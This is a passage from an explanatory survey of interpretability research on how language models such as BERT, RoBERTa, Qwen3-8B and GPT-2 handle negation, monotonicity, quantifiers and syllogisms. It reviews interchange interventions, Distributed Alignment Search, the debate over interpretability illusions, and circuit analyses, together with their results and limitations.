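| base after the swap | These are not trees / These are not elms | more general (from the source) | yes | does not entail |

The model should answer "entails" in both original runs, so if the copied vector held the source's final answer, the swap would not change the answer. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change, because the base's "not" reverses the relation copied from the source.

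Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places to make swaps: the premise noun, the hypothesis noun and the special token at the start of the input, in each of BERT's 12 layers. Probes did little to narrow the choice, because they could recover the word relation with high accuracy and selectivity from 34 of the 36 places. Testing all pairs of items at every place would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so the researchers tried random swaps at each place and chose the most promising place, the hypothesis noun in layer 3. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of items.

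They then searched for groups of items in which every swap between two members gave the answer the algorithm predicted. Each group had to include both word relations, because with only one, the algorithm would never predict a change, and even a hidden state with no influence on the answer would pass. The search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items.

### Does BERT "partially embed" the algorithm?

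Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation. They calculate that if swaps affected the answer at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth.

This rules out pure chance, but the calculation treats the swaps as independent. Similar nouns probably have similar hidden states, so a swap that works for one noun is likely to work for others like it. The largest group does consist of related items, and it contains only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI.

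The four groups contain 245 items, about 9 per cent of the dataset. If BERT had stored the word relation in the same form at this place for every item, all the items it answered correctly would have formed one large group. The small groups suggest that a relation copied from one family of nouns often doesn't work in another. The researchers also chose the groups because they fitted the algorithm, and did not then predict the results of swaps on new items.

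But 9 per cent is a minimum, because the search for groups was not exhaustive and BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector. "Partially" is therefore justified if it means that the algorithm describes how BERT handles some families of nouns. The swaps don't show that BERT has a general procedure for nouns and negation.

These results also provide little evidence about monotonicity in general. The algorithm's second step checks for the word "not", which is all MoNLI requires. A model that followed the algorithm perfectly could still fail on "few" or on the restrictor of "every".

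### Distributed Alignment Search

Swapping a whole hidden state is imprecise, because one vector can hold several pieces of information. Swapping only some of its numbers may not isolate one piece either, since each piece can be spread over many numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes "and". The network adds the two numbers in its hidden state, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero.

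| Input | First number | Second number | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| false, true, with the first number from "true, true" | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| false, true, with the first input's direction from "true, true" | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying the first input from "true, true" into "false, true" should give "true". Swapping the first number doesn't do this, because each number depends on both inputs. But if we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, one axis depends only on the first input and the other only on the second. Swapping along the first rotated axis changes both numbers and gives the right answer.

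Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Researchers choose a hidden state and the number of dimensions to swap. These dimensions form a subspace of the hidden state.
2. They swap the subspace between many pairs of inputs and compare the model's answers with those of the algorithm.
3. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the number of mismatches, leaving the model itself unchanged.
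4. They report the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model they had trained on MoNLI until it made no errors. They searched the hidden state of the special token for the word relation and for whether the sentences contained "not". When they swapped 256 dimensions for each in layer 9, the model gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time. This fell to 51 per cent when they instead swapped the individual numbers that best matched the learned directions.

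This is far better than the 9 per cent coverage of the 2020 study, and it includes swaps of negation as well as of the word relation. In MoNLI, the presence of "not" determines the direction of monotonicity, so swapping negation is nearly the same as swapping a downward context for an upward one. But because "not" and downward contexts always occur together in this dataset, the swaps can't show whether the model represents direction or only detects "not".

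The 100 per cent figure should also be treated with caution, because it is the best of three runs and the researchers measured it on the same data they used to find the rotation. They also tried DAS on untrained networks that performed a different task at chance level. DAS could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but it could in very large ones, because they had more random patterns to exploit. Some of DAS's success can therefore come from the search for a rotation rather than from anything the network has learned.

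A further test showed that the subspace thought to hold the word relation mostly recorded the two nouns themselves. The researchers divided the subspace into two parts, looking for one that held the premise noun and another that held the hypothesis noun. Swaps based on this division were up to 98 per cent accurate.

BERT may therefore work out the relation only later, or never store it separately from the nouns. This may also explain why the 2020 swaps worked best within families of nouns, although that study used a different model and hidden state. Although DAS did not find an abstract relation in BERT, it did find one in a simple network trained to compare pairs of objects, where the researchers could not divide the representation of "the same" into the identities of the objects.

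### Can a learned subspace mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a successful swap may create a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. They demonstrate this with a network that outputs whatever number it receives. Its hidden state has three numbers:

- The first copies the input but has no effect on the output.
- The second is always zero, but the network would double it and add it to the output if it changed.
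- The third copies the input, and the network adds it to the output.

For an input of 2 the hidden state is (2, 0, 2), and for an input of 6 it is (6, 0, 6). Only the third number carries the input to the output. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, with 2 as the base and 6 as the source, changes the hidden state to (4, 2, 2) and the output to 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The swap has the predicted effect without changing the third number, because it adds half the difference between the two inputs' first numbers to the second number.

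The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". It has to continue with the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task, but using DAS, the researchers found a direction in that block that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it made the model choose the wrong one.

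| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Wrong name chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the whole feed-forward block | −8 | 0.0 |
| the direction DAS found in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| the same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| the direction DAS found in the layer's hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| the same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

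Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. If the block carried the order of the names, this swap should have worked at least as well as swapping one direction. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that can't influence the model's output, as in the toy network. The direction in the layer's hidden state passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues conclude that swaps in hidden states between layers are less likely to mislead than swaps inside feed-forward blocks.

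Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, dispute this criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the critics' definition can classify even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The toy network gives the reply some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their labels for its directions are artificial, because with different axes the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the input. They argue that real cases differ because such a change of axes would have to mix separate parts of the model. The two sides may also disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, co-authored the published version of the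 criticism (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

The MoNLI swaps used hidden states between layers, where the problem is less likely. But the 51 per cent result for individual numbers doesn't rule it out, because a misleading direction could also beat individual numbers. Tests on new inputs, and tests of whether the model does worse without the subspace, would give better evidence.

### Removing the direction of monotonicity

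Rozanova and colleagues tried such a removal on NLI-XY, a dataset that labels each context as upward or downward and each pair of phrases by their relation. They trained a linear probe to read the direction of monotonicity from the special token's final hidden state, then deleted the part the probe had used. They repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing, then had the model answer from what was left.

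If a model relied on monotonicity direction, removing it should have lowered accuracy. For the RoBERTa model trained on HELP, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points, from 79.8 per cent. Removing the word relation, or both together, also had almost no effect, although the right answer depends only on these two features.

RoBERTa may still use one or both features, because the procedure can fail to remove the information it targets. When Rozanova and colleagues used it to remove information about the right answer itself, accuracy fell by just 1.6 points. A model can't choose right answers from a hidden state that contains no information about them, so a lot of that information must have remained. The researchers suggest that the procedure removed too few of the hidden state's many dimensions.

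They then kept only the directions that the probes had used and deleted everything else instead. Accuracy rose steeply as they kept more directions from the probes for word relation, but with the probes for monotonicity it rose only slightly faster than with random directions. Random directions were hard to beat, because as few as three could sometimes restore the original accuracy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether RoBERTa uses monotonicity to reach its answers.

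### Changing the context or the words

The same group also measured how models respond to changes in the text, in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) and a revised version, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024). They changed either the context or the pair of phrases in an NLI-XY item and kept the other the same. Some changes reverse the right answer and others preserve it.

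"There are no students yet" entails "there are no first-year students yet". Replacing "students" with "people" and "first-year students" with "women" preserves the entailment, so a model's answer should stay the same. "There's a cat on the pc" entails "there's a cat on the machine", but replacing "pc" with "tree" and "machine" with "fruit tree" breaks the entailment, so the answer should change.

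The researchers made between 14,270 and 25,960 changes of each kind and counted how often the models' answers changed. The table gives the results for changes to the pair of phrases. A perfect model would score 100 in the first column of figures and 0 in the second.

| Model | Changed its answer when it should (%) | Changed its answer when it shouldn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| BERT with HELP | 36.1 | 33.2 |
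| RoBERTa | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| BART | 61.8 | 34.2 |
| BART with HELP | 76.6 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on four NLI datasets | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| InfoBERT | 67.4 | 29.1 |

All the models except BERT responded much more often to changes that mattered than to changes that didn't. BERT responded about equally often to both, as if the relation between the phrases made no difference. But the 2023 version warns that NLI models number their answers differently and asks others to check that the researchers matched them correctly. BERT's results in the group's other studies also raise doubts about the matching.

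Changing the context tests monotonicity more directly, and the models differed more on this test. RoBERTa and BART, trained only on ordinary NLI data, seldom changed their answers when a new context required it. RoBERTa changed its answer slightly less often in those cases than when the new context kept the same direction, which Rozanova and colleagues attribute to sampling. The versions trained on HELP changed their answers most often when the direction changed. The RoBERTa model trained on four large datasets was among the least responsive, so more training data alone did not have this effect.

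RoBERTa without HELP also had one of the best scores for ignoring irrelevant changes in context, but a model that ignores all contexts would get a perfect score on that measure. The researchers suggest in the 2023 version that such models answer "entails" whenever the hypothesis contains the more general phrase, whatever the context. This is the same upward bias that appeared in the tests of monotonicity inference.

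These estimates show that HELP makes context matter more to a model's answers, but not that the model uses monotonicity. One of the changes replaces "you can't live without fruit" with "all fruit study English". This changes the direction from upward to downward, but it also changes nearly everything else in the sentence. A model that simply reversed its answer on seeing "all" would respond correctly.

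Training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI from 94.1 to 66.8 per cent, with "contradicts" and "neither" counted as one answer. The training may have replaced one narrow rule with another.

### Negation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini

The experiments on MoNLI and NLI-XY used models trained for inference tasks. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied two unmodified general-purpose decoder models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct. They gave each model one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

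They hypothesize that a model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event (the same subject, verb and object) and whether they have the same polarity (both affirmative or both negated). Polarity should affect the answer only if the events match.

| Assumption | Claim | Same event? | Polarities agree? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | yes | yes | true |
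| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | yes | no | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | no | irrelevant | cannot be determined |

An affirmative sentence has polarity +1 and a negated one −1. The product of the two sentences' polarities is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Under the hypothesis, this product is then multiplied by 1 if the events match and by 0 if they don't. The result is +1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "cannot be determined".

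The two models' answers followed this pattern. In prompts with three assumptions, adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in one of the other assumptions. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" almost every time, so the task is not trivial for models of this size.

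Doan and colleagues then used DAS to look for each piece of information in the hidden states. They learned the subspaces on one set of events and tested them on another, which avoids a weakness of the MoNLI results. They also designed swaps to rule out other interpretations. For example, to test a subspace thought to hold the claim's polarity, the source can differ from the base in the polarities of both the assumption and the claim. The two prompts then have the same answer, because the polarities agree in the source exactly if they agree in the base. Copying only the claim's polarity should reverse the base's answer, while copying the source's answer would leave it unchanged.

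The table gives the accuracy of swaps at the last token of the claim, using the worst result among these checks.

| Information swapped | Phi-4 Mini (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 88.1 |
| whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The models also depended on these subspaces. Replacing the agreement subspace's contents with those from random prompts lowered accuracy by 50 to 60 points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size. Makelov and colleagues' block would probably have failed this test, because the model hardly used it.

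The result for agreement is the most accurate but also the hardest to interpret. If the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is "true", so a subspace that held only the model's decision between "true" and "false" would pass all the checks in the table. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the subspace holds agreement or the decision. They also found that the subspace, learned from sentences with "did not", worked for "never" and "failed to". The models may represent negation independently of its wording, but a subspace for the final decision would transfer just as well.

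Doan and colleagues copied the agreement subspace from prompts in which the events don't match into prompts in which they do. Such swaps could help because the answer to the mismatched prompts is "cannot be determined" whether or not the polarities agree.

| Events in the source | Polarity relation in the source | Predicted effect on the base | Phi-4 Mini (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
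| match | same as in the base | answer stays the same | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| match | opposite | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| don't match | same as in the base | answer stays the same | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| don't match | opposite | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |

A source without a matching event usually changed the answer, even when its polarities had the same relation to each other as the base's did. So the subspace doesn't transfer agreement between cases with a matching event and cases without one. The models may work out whether polarities agree only after finding a matching event, or they may represent agreement differently when there is none.

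The way Doan and colleagues searched for the subspace may also be partly responsible. Whenever they swapped from a source without a match into a base with one, the source had the opposite polarity relation to the base. A rule that reversed the answer whenever the source had no match would have fitted all of those swaps. A search that also included sources with the same relation as the base might find a subspace that transfers.

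There is better evidence that event matching controls the effect of polarity. Doan and colleagues started with prompts whose events didn't match, so the answer was "cannot be determined". They copied the "events match" state from one source and the agreement subspace from another. Together, the two swaps produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 92 to 99 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 63 to 92 per cent for Phi-4 Mini. Neither swap alone succeeded more than 12.5 per cent of the time. The two subspaces clearly interact, but the second source had no matching event either, so it may have contributed something other than agreement.

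Even if the hypothesis is right about these prompts, it does not cover quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", so the correct answer is "false". But the sentences have different subjects, so under the hypothesis the events don't match and the model would answer "cannot be determined". To answer correctly, a model has to recognise that "no one" includes John, which is an inference from a larger set to a smaller one. The hypothesis has no step for this inference, only a check for whether the events are identical. Doan and colleagues list this example as a limitation and did not test how the two models answer it.

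## Has computation specific to quantifiers been found inside models?

Researchers have not yet clearly isolated the meaning of "no one" or any other quantifier inside a language model. They came closest with a version of BERT trained on sentences with two quantifiers. In decoder models, they have found a mechanism for completing syllogisms, but they haven't tested whether it responds to the quantifiers.

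### What would count as evidence?

Suppose a researcher claims that a hidden state represents the meaning of "some", which is that two sets overlap. The state should meet these conditions:

- It encodes the relation between the sets, not just the word or the direction of monotonicity.
- It controls the answer. If we copy it from "some students passed" into a run on "no students passed", the model should start to infer that someone passed and stop inferring that no first-years passed.
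- It carries over to paraphrases and new nouns. Copying the state from "at least one nurse smokes" should have the same effect.

Each condition excludes a simpler explanation. A state that only recorded the word "some" would probably fail when the source sentence contained "at least one". A state that only recorded direction could not distinguish "at least five" from "at least six". To test whether the state records more than direction, researchers could describe a class in which exactly five students passed, and copy the state for "at least six" into a run on "at least five students passed". If it does, the model's answer should change from "true" to "false".

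The computation should also be specific to quantifiers. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of a model's components that causes a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across tasks in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits built from whole components, such as attention heads, were similar across examples of the same task, but they also resembled the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons differed between tasks but also varied between examples of the same task. If researchers found attention heads necessary for processing sentences with "some", they would still have to check whether the same heads are necessary for sentences without quantifiers.

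### Sentences with two quantifiers

The most detailed search for computation specific to quantifiers used a dataset called Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), which Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) described in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. Every sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, and each noun has one of the quantifiers "every", "some", "no" and "not every". A sentence can also contain adjectives, an adverb and a negation, as in "every tall student does not eagerly read some old book". With 100 words each for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in their different positions, more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs are possible.

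The researchers removed most of the difficulties that don't come from combining quantifiers. Scope always follows word order, so no sentence is ambiguous. Words in matching positions are either identical or unrelated, so solving the task doesn't require knowing that puppies are dogs. The researchers used an automatic theorem prover to determine the right answers, assuming that every term applies to something but not to everything. "Every student passed" therefore entails "some student passed" in this dataset.

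Geiger and colleagues also wanted the test to be fair, which they define as having training data that show what each step in combining the pieces does with every possible input. Otherwise a model could fail because the data didn't determine the right rule. Even on fair data, the standard networks they trained did poorly. Only networks designed to process the two sentences together, phrase by phrase, reached high accuracy, though they still made errors.

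The dataset has a shortcut. The researchers point out that only "not", "no" and "not every" can produce contradictions. Two sentences that contradict each other contain an odd number of these expressions in total, while a pair in which one entails the other contains an even number. A model could count the expressions and answer "contradicts" for an odd number and "entails" for an even one. It would get only the "neither" items wrong. Since the three answers are equally common, it would score 67 per cent without using the difference between "every" and "some".

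### Projectivity signatures

Natural logic offers a way to compute the answers step by step. It works directly on phrases instead of first translating sentences into formulas. Earlier versions dealt mainly with inclusion, which is what monotonicity covers. MacCartney and Manning (2009) added exclusion in *An extended model of natural logic*. MQNLI uses their seven relations between two phrases:

- The phrases are equivalent, like "couch" and "sofa".
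- The first is more specific, like "crow" and "bird".
- The first is more general, like "bird" and "crow".
- They exclude each other and together cover everything, like "human" and "nonhuman".
- They exclude each other but leave something out, like "cat" and "dog".
- They overlap and together cover everything, like "animal" and "nonhuman".
- They are independent, like "hungry" and "hippo".

A projectivity signature specifies how a quantifier or other operator changes these relations. The table shows these changes for pairs of sentences with the same quantifier and subject but different predicates.

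| First predicate / second predicate | every student | some student | no student |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed with distinction / passed | first entails second | first entails second | second entails first |
| passed / passed with distinction | second entails first | second entails first | first entails second |
| passed / did not pass | cannot both be true | cannot both be false | cannot both be true |
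| passed with distinction / did not pass | cannot both be true | independent | independent |

The first two rows describe monotonicity, and the other two add information that its direction leaves out. "Every" and "some" are both upward monotone in their nuclear scope, but they differ in both of the other rows. For example, "every student passed" and "every student did not pass" can't both be true, while "some student passed" and "some student did not pass" can. Signatures therefore capture more of a quantifier's meaning than direction alone does.

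In MQNLI, the two sentences can also have different quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", so each ordered pair of quantifiers needs its own joint signature. Four quantifiers make 16 such pairs. Exchanging the quantifiers can reverse the direction of entailment between a general term like "animal" and a more specific one like "dog". "Every animal barks" entails "some dog barks", while "every dog barks" entails "some animal barks", and the same holds for any other predicate.

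### An example computed up the tree

The computation follows a tree, from pairs of words, through pairs of phrases, to the pair of sentences. For example, the premise might be "every student ate some red apple" and the hypothesis "some tall student ate some apple".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation of premise phrase to hypothesis phrase |
|---|---|---|
| red apple | apple | more specific |
| ate | ate | equivalent |
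| ate some red apple | ate some apple | more specific |
| student | tall student | more general |
| every student ate some red apple | some tall student ate some apple | entails |

The relation between the verb phrases comes from the relations in the two rows above it and the joint signature for "some" and "some". The last row combines that result with the relation between "student" and "tall student", using the joint signature for "every" and "some". The inference is valid. If every student ate a red apple, every tall student did too, and since we assume there are tall students, at least one of them ate an apple.

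The last step uses only the fact that one verb phrase is more specific than the other, whether the phrases are about eating apples or reading books. If a network works like this, it should have a hidden state that holds this relation, and that state should work just as well when we copy it from a sentence about books into one about apples.

### The search for the tree in BERT

In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues looked for this tree inside two networks trained on MQNLI. BERT scored 88.5 per cent, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, scored 46.3 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The counting shortcut would score higher than the BiLSTM did, but far too low to explain BERT's result.

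The researchers tested whether the tree was a causal abstraction of the network. A tree is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the tree's nodes to parts of the network so that changing a node and changing the matching part have the same effect on the answer. This requires more than giving the same answers as the tree, because a network could reach those answers another way.

They used interchange interventions, the swaps of hidden states described earlier. For example, the base can be the sentences about apples, and the source can be the premise "no teacher read some book" with the hypothesis "no teacher read some old book". In the source, the premise's verb phrase is more general than the hypothesis's, whereas in the base it is more specific. The right answer for both pairs is "entails".

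If we put "more general" into the tree for the base, the answer becomes "neither". We would get the same answer for "every student ate some apple" and "some tall student ate some red apple", where nothing follows because the apples may all have been green. A network that stores the relation between verb phrases should change its answer to "neither" after the swap. As on MoNLI, copying only the source's final answer would leave the answer unchanged.

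Geiger and colleagues made such swaps between every pair of 1,000 examples, almost a million ordered pairs for each hidden state tested. They measured success by the size of the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the answer the tree predicted.

This measure is strict. If each swap independently had a 90 per cent chance of giving the predicted answer, the largest set would contain only about 36 of the 1,000 examples, by the standard estimate for random graphs. If the chance were one in three, it would contain about six. A modest set is therefore compatible with a high success rate, but a set of several hundred would be very unlikely unless the swaps worked systematically. Failures in a real network probably aren't independent, though, as the MoNLI swaps suggested.

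The researchers found hidden states in BERT that behaved like some of the tree's nodes, and concluded that BERT encodes how MQNLI sentences are composed. They found no such structure in the BiLSTM. This makes it less likely that the method would find the tree in every network, although the BiLSTM was an easy test because it had not learned the task.

### Quantifier nodes and phrase nodes

Swaps at quantifier nodes can show that BERT uses the quantifiers, but not that it represents what they mean, so a match there is weaker evidence than a match at a phrase node. A quantifier node holds a joint signature for two quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", and each of the 16 pairs has a different signature. A hidden state that recorded only which two words occurred would therefore pass the same swaps as one that recorded the logical relation between them.

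Probes have the same problem. Those trained on the quantifier words had a selectivity close to zero, because there are so few pairs of quantifiers that a probe can memorise a label for each. There are up to 10,000 pairs of nouns, which are much harder to memorise. The low selectivity therefore isn't evidence that BERT lacks the signatures, but it makes a probe's high accuracy on them almost uninformative.

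At the phrase nodes, many different pairs of phrases share the same relation. "Ate some red apple" is more specific than "ate some apple", just as "read every book" is more specific than "read every old book". If a state copied from one pair works in the other, it must hold something the pairs have in common despite their different verbs, nouns and quantifiers. This is the better evidence that BERT computes with quantifiers, because BERT can't get the relation between verb phrases right in general without using the object's quantifier.

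But the state at a phrase node holds the result of applying a quantifier, not the quantifier's meaning. The same relation can arise without any quantifier, as between "red apple" and "apple". Successful swaps at the verb phrase would show that BERT had computed the relation and used it, but not how it computed it. It might have applied one general rule for "every" or learned separate rules for many combinations of words.

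### The effect of labels for sub-phrases

The training may also have taught BERT the structure that the researchers later found, because it included labels for the relations between sub-phrases as well as for the whole sentences. When the researchers left out the sub-phrase labels, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 54.5 per cent, below what the counting shortcut would give.

Geiger and colleagues included these labels because they define fairness by comparison with a simple learner that memorises what happens at each node of the tree. This learner needs a label at every node, so they argue that any model compared with it should get those labels too. The labels give a model the relations, but training on them does not guarantee that the model uses the relations to answer questions about whole sentences, so the swaps were still needed to test whether it does.

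Even so, the experiment shows what BERT can learn when it is explicitly trained on the steps of natural logic. Language models usually learn from text without such labels. The drop to 54.5 per cent suggests that BERT did not find the tree from the whole sentences alone, or at least did not learn to use it reliably.

The MQNLI results therefore meet only some of the conditions for quantifier-specific computation. The swaps changed BERT's answers, and some worked across different words. But the dataset never expresses "some" as "at least one", so researchers can't use it to test whether a state carries over to such a paraphrase. They could use its equivalent sentences with negation, such as "no student passed" and "every student did not pass", to test whether BERT treats different wordings of the same relation alike, although the tree assigns these sentences different quantifiers.

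### A circuit for syllogisms

The closest work on decoder models is on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and quantifiers such as "all" and "no". *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probability of the correct next word, "C", with that of "B".

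They then changed one of the letters, for example by replacing the second "B" with a new letter so that the premises no longer connected. By copying hidden states and the outputs of attention heads from the original run into the changed one, they found which parts of the model restored its preference for "C". They describe these steps:

1. Some attention heads copy "B" from the first premise, because "A are" was followed by "B" there. This pushes the model towards repeating the premise.
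2. Other heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress "B".
4. Later heads carry information about the letters to the end of the prompt, where the preference shifts to "C".

To check the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of its heads with their averages, which removes information about the particular prompt. The model's preference for "C" fell, so the circuit was necessary for this task. When they did the same to all the other heads instead, the preference recovered completely, so the circuit was also sufficient.

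But the task doesn't require the model to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, since "All A are B" is a premise and therefore also follows from the premises. The circuit helps the model produce the new conclusion instead of repeating a premise. It can do this using only the repetition of "B", without the meaning of "all".

The researchers also changed the terms A, B and C but never the quantifier, so their search was limited to heads that respond to the terms. Sheng and Fu (2026) describe the general problem in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. In the task with Mary and John described earlier, the heads that look necessary can differ depending on whether researchers exchange the names or change the rest of the sentence. Changing "all" to "some" in a syllogism might likewise reveal heads that changing the letters does not.

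Kim and colleagues tested one paraphrase, replacing "all … are" with "each … is", and the circuit still worked. This would happen if the model represented the meaning that "all" and "each" share, but also if the circuit did not use either word. Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing the second premise to "some B are C". "All A are C" would then no longer follow, so a circuit that used the quantifier should stop promoting "C".

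### Syllogisms with "some" and "no"

The study also covered 15 valid forms of syllogism, using "all", "some", "no" and "some … not". GPT-2 Medium was at least 60 per cent accurate on only four of them, all without negation, and the circuit was again necessary and sufficient for these four. The researchers conclude that the mechanism transfers across forms. In each of the four, however, the answer they count as wrong also follows from the premises. For example, "some B are A" and "all B are C" entail "some A are C", but the answer counted as wrong, "some A are B", follows from the first premise alone.

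Comparing equivalent forms gives better evidence about the quantifiers. "No B are C" means the same as "no C are B", and "some A are B" means the same as "some B are A". A model that relied on the meanings of "no" and "some" should therefore do about equally well whichever term comes first. The model chooses between two terms, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Premises | Right conclusion | Accuracy (%) |
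|---|---|---|
| All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C | 59 |
| All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C | 8 |
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C | 84 |
| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C | 43 |
| Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not C | 53 |
| Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not C | 18 |

Changing the order of the terms lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 points. A different order could make a problem somewhat harder even for a reasoner who understood the quantifiers. But in the second row, GPT-2 Medium preferred "no A are B" to the right conclusion 92 per cent of the time, immediately after reading that all A are B. It was apparently repeating the word that followed "A are", regardless of the quantifier. The lower scores in the fourth and sixth rows fit this explanation, because their first premises also contain "A are B".

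When real nouns replaced letters in premises people believe, such as "all men are humans", the circuit was still necessary and restored much of the model's performance. With false premises, such as "all people are blond", it was necessary but no longer sufficient. In another test, the researchers changed only the subject, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. This made almost no difference on average with letters, but with real nouns it considerably weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They conclude that heads carrying knowledge about the world interfere with the circuit, and that the mechanism does not consist of abstract logical rules.

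The researchers found similar suppression in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters and in Llama 3.2 1B. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the suppression happened at the last token instead. The Llama and Qwen models completed the main form with letters correctly every time, so GPT-2 Medium's errors don't indicate how accurate newer models are. The errors may still help explain the mechanism, but the largest model tested had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

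Sheng and Fu give another reason to be cautious about such comparisons between models. They trained small transformers to choose the next step in simple formal proofs and extracted circuits from them in several ways. The circuits from two versions of a model seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much of this overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties at random. So a circuit that preserves a model's behaviour may not be the only one that does.

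### "Most" and "few"

Neither MQNLI nor the syllogism study includes "most" or "few". No known study examines circuits, neurons or learned features for these two words in any model, though one may exist. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that it is still hard to determine why models do badly with quantifiers. Without studies of the models' internals, researchers can't trace the errors to a particular step.

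The gap matters because "most" requires comparing two numbers, while "every", "some", "no" and "not every" do not. A mechanism for these four quantifiers might therefore not help with "most". The mechanisms for counting and comparing described earlier have not been linked to "most".

Researchers have studied how models process related parts of language. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with propositional logic, which has connectives such as "and" and "not" but no quantifiers. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) identifies attention heads that help a model choose a pronoun for one entity or several. The researchers found these heads by changing the heads' outputs and measuring the effect on the pronoun's probability.

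*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, a method that could be applied to quantifiers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features, chosen from hundreds of thousands or millions. These features can be easier to interpret than the individual numbers in a hidden state, because one number often plays a part in several unrelated things. The study interprets each feature by how it behaves, and examines the causal relations between features and the words the model produces.

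A feature for grammatical number would not distinguish quantifiers by meaning. "Most students" and "few students" are both plural but differ in meaning, while "every student" is singular and "all students" is plural although they express the same relation. Researchers could instead look for a feature that is active for "most", "more than half" and "the majority of", and inactive for "many" and "some".

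They could then test whether it controls the model's answers. Suppose nine out of ten students passed. "Few students passed" is false on any reasonable threshold, so copying the state for "most" into a run on that sentence should change the answer from "false" to "true". If only one student passed, the same swap should change the answer from "true" to "false". A state that held only a final answer, or a general bias toward "true", could not produce both changes. To distinguish "most" from "some", the researchers could use a case where four out of ten passed, which makes "some students passed" true and "most students passed" false.

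## Do models recognise both readings of a scope-ambiguous sentence?

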